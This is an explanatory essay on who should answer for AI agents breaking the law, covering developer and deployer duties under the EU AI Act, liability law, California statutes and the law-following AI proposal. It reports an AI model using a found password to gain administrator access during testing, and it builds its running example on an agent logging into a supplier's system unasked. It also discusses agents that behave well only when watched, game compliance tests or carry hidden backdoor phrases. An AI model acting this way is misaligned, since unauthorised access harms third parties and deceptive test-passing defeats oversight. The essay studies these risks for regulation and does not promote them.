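# Who should answer for an AI system's compliance: duties on developers and deployers, or constraints on the model's behaviour

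## What the dispute is about: whom a duty binds and what it requires

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, code or accounts. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people can commit many crimes and civil wrongs at a computer, and that a capable enough agent could commit them too. The law can respond by placing duties on the company that built the agent or the company that runs it, or by constraining how the model is designed to behave. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about which to choose, partly because they use the same phrase for several different arrangements.

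Suppose a company licenses an AI agent from a developer, and an employee asks the agent for a supplier's prices. The agent comes across a password to the supplier's system, uses it to log in although nobody asked it to, and returns with the price list.

Something close to this has happened. SecurityWeek reported that in one of the AI company Anthropic's tests, a model used a password it found on an outside party's system to gain administrator access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that in earlier incidents at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI, the models seemed to stay on their assigned task rather than pursue goals of their own. The agent in the example is also doing its job, and the case is awkward for the law partly because no one is using the agent maliciously.

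### The parties

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how to release it. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity, which in the example is the company that took the licence. The employee who gives the agent its request is the user. A developer that runs its own model internally is also a deployer.

The EU AI Act uses "provider" roughly where others use "developer". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark. A firm that commissions an AI system from someone else and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider, even if it trained nothing. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except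 in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission considers the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model wide enough to cover agents. In American writing, O'Keefe and colleagues use "deploying" differently, to mean making an agent available to others, which is closer to what a developer does at release.

A principal is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. In the example, the principal is the company, and the employee passes on its wishes. Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than computer scientists do. In law, agency is a relationship to which both sides consent, and the agent agrees to act for the principal and under its control. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that software does not consent to anything, and that the financial and criminal penalties used to discipline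 human agents do not work on it. Calling the system an agent therefore does not make the law of agency apply to it.

The comparison is still useful because both kinds of agent work from incomplete instructions. A human agent has implied authority to do what she reasonably understands the task to need. If her principal tells her to send a document overnight and names no courier, she may pick one. If asked for a supplier's prices, she may phone the supplier, but nobody would think she had authority to log into its system with a password she happened to find. Riedl and Desai call the software version of this the errant tool problem, and one of their real cases is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. How far a deployer answers for such excesses is less clear than it looks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), EU law binds the deployer for acts within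 the scope it configured, while American lawyers reason by analogy from agency law and the scope depends heavily on the facts. In the supplier example, the parties would argue over whether "get me the supplier's prices" covers the login.

### Three questions that run together

A legislator who wants to stop logins like this one has to decide whether her rule binds the developer, the deployer, the employee or, less conventionally, the model.

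She also has to decide whether the rule describes a company's conduct or a model's behaviour. A rule of the first kind might require the company to test every agent for misuse of passwords before licensing it. A rule of the second kind might say that no agent may enter a system without the system owner's permission. This choice does not settle whom the rule binds, because a rule about a model's behaviour can still be addressed to the company that made the model. The two questions are separate because, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes, AI agents that take consequential actions will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. One can therefore say that the login was the kind of act the law forbids without saying that anybody broke the law.

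Who pays or is punished is a separate question. The supplier might sue the deployer, the deployer might claim against the developer under a clause in the licence, and the developer might claim on its insurance. The law firm Ashurst lists warranties, indemnities and liability caps as the usual contractual tools for moving the risk along a supply chain. These work only between parties that have a contract, and the supplier in the example probably has none with the developer. *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, makes the same point about English law, where contracts often allocate the risk and the hard cases are those without one. Participants at a Cambridge workshop observed that AI companies already insure themselves against third-party claims (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Liability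 then makes the companies more careful only if insurers can price the risk accurately or take active steps to reduce it.

So someone who proposes to regulate the model rather than the company may mean only that the rule should describe the model's behaviour. In that case, a critic who objects that the proposal lets the company off has misunderstood it.

### What a duty can require, and when it acts

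A duty of care is a duty to take reasonable precautions, and a bad outcome alone does not breach it. Under such a duty, the supplier has to point to carelessness before the login. For example, the developer may never have checked what its agent does with passwords it finds, or the deployer may have given the agent access to every mailbox in the building. How much care is reasonable depends partly on what a company knows. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that Anthropic's own documentation for the model warned that it could be "overly agentic", taking risky actions without first seeking permission. A developer that has given such a warning will find it hard to argue that the login was unforeseeable. But if the developer and deployer both took reasonable care, neither is in breach, and the supplier bears its own loss.

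A duty of result is a duty to bring about or prevent an outcome. If a developer has a duty of result to keep its agent from entering other people's systems without permission, the developer breaches that duty when the agent logs in to one without permission, even if the agent passed every test beforehand.

A process duty is a duty to carry out set steps, such as testing, documenting, reporting or submitting to an audit. One possibility O'Keefe and colleagues suggest is requiring private developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow, and any evaluations of how reliably the agents follow them. Compliance would depend on what the developer disclosed, so a developer that withheld its evaluations would breach the duty even if none of its agents ever accessed a supplier's system, and one that disclosed everything would have met it despite the login.

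Rules also differ in when they act. O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of driving, where licensing rules act before anyone gets hurt and tort liability (the duty to compensate people for civil wrongs) acts afterwards. For AI agents, a rule that acts before harm might forbid the company to deploy the agent until it had reached a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law. A rule that acts after harm would let the supplier sue. Process duties mostly apply before harm, and courts enforce the ordinary duty of care almost entirely afterwards, but the match between the type of duty and its timing is loose. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider civil penalties for an agent's breach of the law that causes no harm. Under such penalties, a regulator could fine somebody over the login even if the supplier had lost nothing.

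Once there is harm, three kinds of liability matter most.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The supplier would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the loss.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. The supplier would have to prove that the agent caused its loss, and anything else the particular rule requires, such as a defect in the product. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful.

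Vicarious liability is one party's liability for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for a wrong its employee committed. If the employee was careless in setting the agent to work, the company might be vicariously liable to compensate the supplier, even though it did nothing wrong itself.

Strict liability applies only where there is harm, but a duty of result can be breached without any. An agent that logs in, looks around and leaves has breached a duty of result, even though the supplier may have no loss to claim for. The two are easy to confuse because good intentions are no excuse under either.

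Whom a duty binds and what it requires can be combined freely. O'Keefe and colleagues draft four sample rules about agents that are not "law-following". An agent is law-following if its design makes it refuse illegal orders and illegal means. Anyone developing an agent would have to take reasonable care that it is law-following, and anyone making an agent available to others would be strictly liable if it is not. The other two rules would prohibit knowingly possessing or knowingly using an agent that is not law-following. All four rules address the same concern about the agent's behaviour, but a developer could take reasonable care and still produce an agent that is not law-following, in which case anyone who made it available to others would be liable.

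### Why a written rule does not execute itself

A model's constraints come from its training, its instructions and the filters placed around it. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a large body of documents, which does not teach it to respect a supplier's password. They then train it further on examples of preferred responses and on scores that people, or another model, have given to its answers. Riedl and Desai describe this stage as raising the probability of some responses and lowering that of others. Several developers publish a written specification of the behaviour they want. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which in its February 2025 version required models to comply with applicable laws, and the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. When the agent is running, it also receives text instructions from the developer, the deployer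 and the user, and it has to work out what they require in situations that the people who wrote them may not have foreseen. A developer or deployer can also add filters, separate software that blocks a request, an answer or a connection, but a filter catches only what somebody designed it to detect. The written rule "do not use credentials that nobody gave you" therefore works through training and through the model's reading of its instructions, which makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, refused between 85 and 99 percent of the requests it should have refused. A legislature cannot set a model's parameters, so a statute affects the model's behaviour only if somebody trains the model, instructs it or restricts it with other software.

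### Three meanings of "constraining the model directly"

A constraint on the model's behaviour can mean a behavioural rule that the state enforces against a company. Such a rule says what a model may or may not do, whoever answers for a breach. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed to make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties when the model's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices similarly cover systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it. A rule like Rhode Island's is a form of developer liability triggered by the model's behaviour, since it would only describe how models should behave if nobody were liable for a breach.

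A second meaning is a design mandate, a legal requirement that a system be built to behave in a stated way. In the example, it might require an agent to refuse to use a password that its principal has no right to use. The proposal for law-following AI would require such designs in some settings, especially in government. A mandate must bind someone who can carry it out, either the developer, who builds the agent, or a deployer whom the law forbids to use any other kind. It also needs a penalty for companies that ignore it, and to that extent it depends on holding companies responsible. It would start to compete with developer liability if a legislature let a company defend itself against the supplier's lawsuit by showing that the agent's design met the mandate. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for that. They say their proposal need not change the background liability rules, and the Cambridge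 workshop's proceedings describe law-following design as a complement to liability that leaves tort claims in place.

The model could take the company's place as the responsible party only if the phrase means a duty borne by the model itself. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", entities that bear legal duties without being legal persons with rights. The idea is attractive partly because an agent can behave far worse than its principal. The employee asked an innocent question, and it seems harsh to hold her or her company fully responsible for a break-in that neither of them wanted. But a duty needs a consequence, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the present arrangement as one in which the responsible person is liable after the act and the agent faces no sanction. If the model's breach excused the developer and the deployer, the supplier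 would be left with a claim against a defendant that owns nothing. Some participants at the Cambridge workshop worried that talk of the model's duties would draw attention away from developers.

O'Keefe and colleagues intend the reverse. In their scheme, developers and principals would have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. The model's duty could even make it easier to hold a company liable, because an employer is vicariously liable only when an employee has committed a tort. To hold the company liable for the login in the same way, a court would first have to find that the agent itself did wrong, not just a person connected with it.

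## Duties placed on developers and deployers

The laws now in force place duties on companies, and the EU AI Act divides those duties in the most detail. It works like product-safety law: regulators check compliance and impose fines, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. The article numbers below follow *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act as it has stood since July 2026.

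### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their intended use, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and machinery. An agent that looks up a supplier's prices falls into neither group, but if the company used an agent to sort job applications, both the company and the developer would have many duties.

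Under Article 16, the provider must ensure that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. It must also run a quality management system, put the system through a conformity assessment before release and keep the technical documentation for ten years under Article 18. A provider with reason to think the system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The technical requirements are matters of degree, although "ensure" sounds like a duty of result. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and a system that is "as resilient as possible" to errors, so a provider can meet that standard even if its agent makes a serious mistake.

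Under Article 26, a deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

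The provider has to warn the deployer of foreseeable circumstances in which the system may be dangerous, and the deployer has to report serious incidents to the provider. They also share responsibility for human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider either builds oversight measures into the system, such as a stop button, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. This division makes sense if the provider knows more about the system and the deployer knows more about the setting in which it runs.

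Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company would become a provider if it licensed a general office agent for price research and then used it to sort job applications. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to prohibit such changes broadly in their terms. A customer that ignores the prohibition takes on all of the provider's duties and has no right under the Act to the developer's help.

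Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the EU AI Act. Article 53 requires them to document how they trained and tested the model, and to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

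A business that adapts an existing model seldom takes on these duties. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission set a rough threshold: the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Most businesses that fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, use far less.

### Dates and powers after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single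 reading* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first old deadline. Most systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent infringements, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15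 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for the AI Office among the Omnibus's main changes.

The Omnibus also separates the duties of providers and deployers unusually clearly. From 2 December 2026 it prohibits certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. As the European Parliament and Council explain in a recital, a provider breaches the ban by marketing a system intended to generate such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The provider is responsible for the safeguards because it is the one that can build them. A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system to generate such material intentionally, so doing so by accident is not a breach, even if the provider's safeguards were inadequate.

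By the same reasoning, the developer, not the company that only wanted a price list, would answer for an agent that readily uses passwords it comes across. But the Act has no such rule for unauthorised logins. The developer may well have duties under Article 55, but access to one supplier's price list falls far short of a systemic risk. The supplier may complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but it has to rely on other law to get its money back.

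### Compensation in Europe

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise later from things still under its control, such as its own updates. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

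Proving a defect in a trained model is expensive, so the directive makes it easier for claimants. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes the defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. In most member states it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

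None of this helps the supplier in the example, a business that has lost its price list to a customer's agent. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property and data used purely for professional purposes.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed another directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims by any type of victim for any type of damage. In some cases it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The supplier therefore has to rely on whichever member state's ordinary fault-based law applies, and most of the evidence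 it needs is on the developer's and the company's servers.

### The United States: no excuse for autonomy

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey of the existing rules, reports that the leading authority on agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, which makes it hard for a company to disown what its agent did. Both deployers and suppliers have faced claims. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a customer, and a federal court in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, which supplied the hiring software. Computer crime laws are harder to apply to suppliers because, as Dickinson Wright points out, they generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and the supplier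 may not have known about the agent's login.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and may show that somebody else was at fault. Assembly Bill 316, which added the section, received the Assembly's final approval by 78 votes to none and became law in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

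Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it does seem narrow, because the section creates no new claim. The supplier would still have to rely on an existing one, such as breach of the general duty of ordinary care, which the California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316*, lists as existing law. That claim may fail, because negligence law often does not compensate purely financial loss. The section also does not divide the loss between developer and deployer. Each can blame the other, and a court can apportion the fault.

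Leaving foreseeability open also lets developers make some of the barred argument in another form. A developer that cannot deny responsibility on the ground that the agent acted on its own can still argue, on much the same facts, that nobody could have foreseen the agent using the password. Unlike the autonomy defence, which would have worked however much the developer knew, this argument can fail on the evidence. If the developer's own tests had turned up similar logins, the supplier can produce the test results.

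### Process duties in the states

Several states have placed process duties on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

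New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern with a shorter deadline and higher penalties. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 also imposes process duties.

The California and New York statutes place no duties on a company that merely licenses an agent, and neither gives a victim the right to sue. Their thresholds are also high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent could take price lists from a thousand suppliers and still fall far below that threshold.

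Federal law may still override these statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would pre-empt them. The order does not itself override any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, so developers must still comply with the state statutes.

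### Who can prevent the login most cheaply?

These laws divide the burden differently, and a legislator has to decide which division is best. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they prevent, and will otherwise pay for the harm.

The developer controls the agent's training and sees how it behaves for all its customers. The company decides which mailboxes the agent can read, which accounts it can use and what task it gets. To compare these advantages, suppose the developer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a login like the one in the example, and each such login costs the supplier $200,000. The expected loss is then $2,000 per customer per year.

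The developer can train the agent to leave stray passwords alone and make it ask for approval before any login that nobody has set up. This costs $400,000 a year, or $400 per customer, plus about $100 of each customer's staff time for the approvals. It cuts the chance of a login to 0.3 percent. The company can instead keep the agent away from mailboxes that contain passwords and restrict the sites it can visit. That costs $800 and cuts the chance to 0.2 percent. If both act, and neither precaution changes how well the other works, the chance falls to 0.06 percent.

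| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss that remains | Total per customer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The developer | $500 | $600 | $1,100 |
| The company | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Both | $1,300 | $120 | $1,420 |

The employee could also watch every step the agent takes, but that would cost thousands of dollars in working time and defeat the purpose of having an agent. On these figures, the developer should act and the company should not, because the company's $800 would prevent only another $480 of loss. The company's precaution is more effective, but the developer's is cheaper because the developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over all its customers. With fewer than 800 customers, the company should act instead of the developer.

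Now suppose the company switches off the approval step because its staff find it irritating. This saves $100 of their time but raises the chance of a login from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, which adds $1,000 to the expected loss. The company is now the cheapest avoider, since it only has to leave the step on. The law is mostly consistent with this. Ignoring the provider's instructions would breach Article 26 if the system were high-risk, and in California the developer could point to the company's fault. But if the developer knows that half its customers switch the step off, it might do better to remove the switch.

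Suppose instead that the company fine-tunes the model on its own purchasing records, in which the buyers often log in with shared passwords. The agent learns to do the same, and the chance returns to 1 percent. Rerunning the developer's password test on the new version might cost the company $300, against an added expected loss of $1,400. The developer cannot test a version it has never seen, but it can supply the test and warn customers that fine-tuning may undo its training. If the fine-tuning happens on the developer's servers, the developer can run the test for every customer and regains its advantage of scale.

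California's section 1714.46 covers those who "modified" AI. The EU AI Act is narrower, and treats a company that fine-tunes a model as a provider only if it modifies a high-risk system or uses a great deal of computing power. A company that does neither can therefore remove a safeguard with a small amount of fine-tuning, without anyone becoming responsible for testing the result.

Who can prevent harm changes most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and whoever runs it need not install the approval step, which is separate software. The developer sees no logs and cannot switch anything off, so its last effective precaution is deciding whether to publish. After release, whoever runs the model can almost always take precautions most cheaply, but that person may be anonymous or have no money, in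 which case making them bear the loss prevents very little harm.

It is harder to set the right liability for publishing a model than for training one. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI mostly resembles ordinary products, and that the difficulties come from very complex systems and from those whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer. A freely published model clearly belongs to the second group. If its developer had to pay for all the harm it caused but earned nothing from its benefits, the developer might withhold a model that was worth publishing. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives this as one reason to prefer negligence to strict liability.

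As a compromise, the EU AI Act exempts freely published models from most documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. The Commission can ask the developer of a model that poses a high risk to society to recall it, but a recall does not affect copies people have already downloaded. The Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model is not liable under it, but a company that sells a product containing the model is.

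The cheapest-avoider test is hard to apply because nobody has the figures. Neither a court nor a company with one agent and no incidents can easily find out whether the chance of a login was 0.3 or 0.8 percent. The developer comes closest to knowing, because it can run the same test thousands of times and collect reports from all its customers. This is a reason to put the first share of the loss on the developer when the costs are uncertain, and to move it to the deployer when the deployer has changed the system, for example by removing a safeguard or fine-tuning the model.

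### Contracts that pass the loss on

Developers can try to undo any such allocation in their contract terms. Dickinson Wright report that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Contracts have been shifting responsibility to customers while lawmakers, including the sponsors of a federal bill on agents that hack, have been trying to hold developers to account.

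A contract term making the customer responsible does not bind the supplier, who never signed it. If the law makes the developer liable to the supplier, the developer must pay and then try to recover the money from its customer. It can do so only if the customer promised to reimburse it, and a bare statement that the customer is responsible may not amount to such a promise. If the customer is insolvent, the developer bears the loss. The Product Liability Directive goes further and forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract. A developer also cannot contract out of its duties under the EU AI Act, because the regulator fines whoever the Act treats as the provider. California's section 1714.46 is weaker because it removes a defence but does not stop a developer from requiring its customers to cover its losses.

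Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to use an AI system, such as a driver who buys an autonomous car, from people who are merely exposed to one, such as a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in the treatment. Letting contracts decide who bears the loss is easier to defend in the driver's case, because the driver could have bought something else. In the supplier example, the company chose to use the system and the supplier was merely exposed to it.

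Even if the supplier gets paid, the term can weaken the developer's reason to be careful. In the invented figures, the developer's precautions reduce the expected loss by $1,400 per customer. If customers have to reimburse the developer for every claim, that saving goes to them. A well-informed customer would pay $400 more for the safer agent, and the developer would still do the training. But a customer that cannot tell a safe agent from a dangerous one will not pay extra, and the developer then has no financial reason to spend the $400,000. So these terms leave the victim's rights intact but can defeat the purpose of holding the developer liable, most likely where customers know least. Rules that make developers publish their test results would help customers bargain.

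### Can a company comply while its model misbehaves?

One objection to process duties is that a developer can fulfil all of them and still release an agent that logs into other people's systems. A company that knows it will be judged on its documents may put its effort into those instead of the agent's behaviour. The supplier cares more about whether the agent leaves passwords alone than about how well it is documented.

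Ramakrishnan gives the best reply, although he mainly defends tort law. Liability after the fact can discourage developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them, because their findings may later be used against them in court. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, so he considers liability alone inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". Duties to test and disclose make it harder for a developer to gain by staying ignorant. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating properly before any harm occurs.

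Process duties can also strengthen a later claim. The supplier can compare a developer's published framework with what the developer actually did, and under the Product Liability Directive a court can presume a defect if a mandatory safety rule was breached. Some laws also let regulators act even when a company has complied. Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system complies with every rule but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove the danger. The Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models when its own evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk.

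The reply is stronger where the process duty is accompanied by a victim's right to sue or a regulator's power to act on the system's behaviour, because testing and disclosure make both more effective. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give the supplier neither. If the developer's framework never mentioned stray passwords, the developer could follow it fully, and the supplier would be left with an ordinary negligence claim and all its difficulties.

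## Rules written about the model's behaviour

Behavioural rules cover what process duties miss, which is the model's own actions, such as a login. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is law-following AI. Narrower rules already exist for driverless cars, companion chatbots and image generators.

### Refusing illegal orders and illegal means

O'Keefe and colleagues begin with a loyal agent, one that consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. Such an agent may or may not break the law when doing so would help its principal. They call a loyal agent an "AI henchman" if it breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. A henchman still often obeys the law, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because the harm of getting caught would outweigh the time saved. A law-following agent is also loyal, but it refuses to break the law even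 when nobody would find out.

A law-following agent would refuse if the employee told it to break into the supplier's system. In the example, the employee only asked for prices, so the agent has to avoid using illegal means to do a lawful task. It would not use the password, and would either report that it could not find the prices or write to the supplier and ask for them.

Human agents already work under a similar rule. In American law, an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and an agent who carries out an unlawful one is personally liable. O'Keefe and colleagues also draw on company law. American states grant charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their duty of good faith. These rules aim to make companies law-abiding by design, as well as fining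 them afterwards. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called this regulating through architecture, and a speed bump is the standard example. The method suits software because people design every part of it.

Companies might not build law-following agents unless the law requires it. Every constraint makes an agent less useful to its principal in some way, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect strong demand for henchmen, agents that would break the law for their principals. They expect some of this demand to come from ordinary people who would not mind if their agents cut a few corners. A developer that sells only law-following agents could lose those customers to a competitor.

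### Which laws, and how an agent would read them

The proposal does not require agents to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and much less about offences like jaywalking. They would let an agent run some legal risk, because the law is often uncertain and legal systems need some disobedience to develop. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say they have no strong opinion on how to regulate agents that work for private principals. They are firm only about agents that exercise the government's most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment.

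Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that somebody would have to translate each law into computer code. In Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's example, a court orders a robot not to take race into account, and a programmer has to turn the order into instructions the robot can execute. Such translation is very hard for terms like "reasonable" or "without authorisation", which have no exact formula. A language model can read the statute as written, look up the cases and apply them to the facts.

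Models have also improved at legal reasoning. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, although language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues write in their report on the 2025 Cambridge workshop that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. But an agent that can explain computer crime law may still break it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that most legal tests measure how well a system performs legal tasks, and few measure whether an agent obeys the law while doing something else.

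Where the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule than to rely on its own reading, which might lead it to act on a radically unorthodox conclusion. Predicting a court's ruling ties the agent's judgment to a human authority. The prediction must exclude some considerations, so an agent may not conclude that a login is lawful because it could hide the evidence or because the president might issue a pardon. The method fails for the many rules that bind the American executive but are unlikely ever to come before a court.

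The agent's compliance also depends on whose law applies. Suppose the supplier keeps its price list on a server in Germany, the company is in Texas and the developer is in California. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the applicable law could depend on the location of the system, its servers, its developer, its deployer, its user or the people it affects. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. The choice may matter little for the login, since most countries prohibit unauthorised access, but it matters more for an agent that writes advertisements or collects personal data.

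### Enforcement from development to use

The four sample rules described earlier cover every stage from development to use. O'Keefe and colleagues consider how to enforce them, both before deployment and after an agent has broken the law.

After the event, a court could treat the use of a henchman as careless in itself, so the supplier would not have to prove carelessness separately. A legislature could extend negligence to purely financial losses that an agent causes by acting criminally. Without that change, the supplier's claim may fail because its loss is purely financial. Courts could also award punitive damages against a reckless developer, and Congress could let people harmed by the federal government's henchmen sue it despite its usual immunity.

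O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is enough where the stakes are high. A capable agent may hide what it did, causation may be hard to prove, and the company responsible may be unable to pay. They therefore want government agents to be tested before deployment and permitted only if they reach a minimum score. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding for buying and running agents. For private agents, one option is an approval system like the one for new drugs, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry about its effects on innovation and personal liberty. They would rather impose advance requirements on developers than on civilian users, because there are few developers and they can absorb the cost.

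Some of their suggestions involve no punishment. If a henchman talks someone into a bad contract, the law could let that person cancel it, and courts could set aside official orders that come from a henchman. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a digital identity certifying that it follows the law. Chip makers could design hardware that runs only certified agents.

Rules about a model's behaviour depend almost entirely on a test that can tell a law-following agent from a henchman, and such a test is difficult to build. A careful henchman behaves well whenever it might get caught, so it may also behave well in the test. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can be sure an agent obeys the law as strictly when nobody is watching. They also raise the possibility of a hidden backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches the constraints off. Without a reliable test,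 a certificate would show mainly that the developer had trained its agent to pass.

### The arguments for built-in obedience, and the replies

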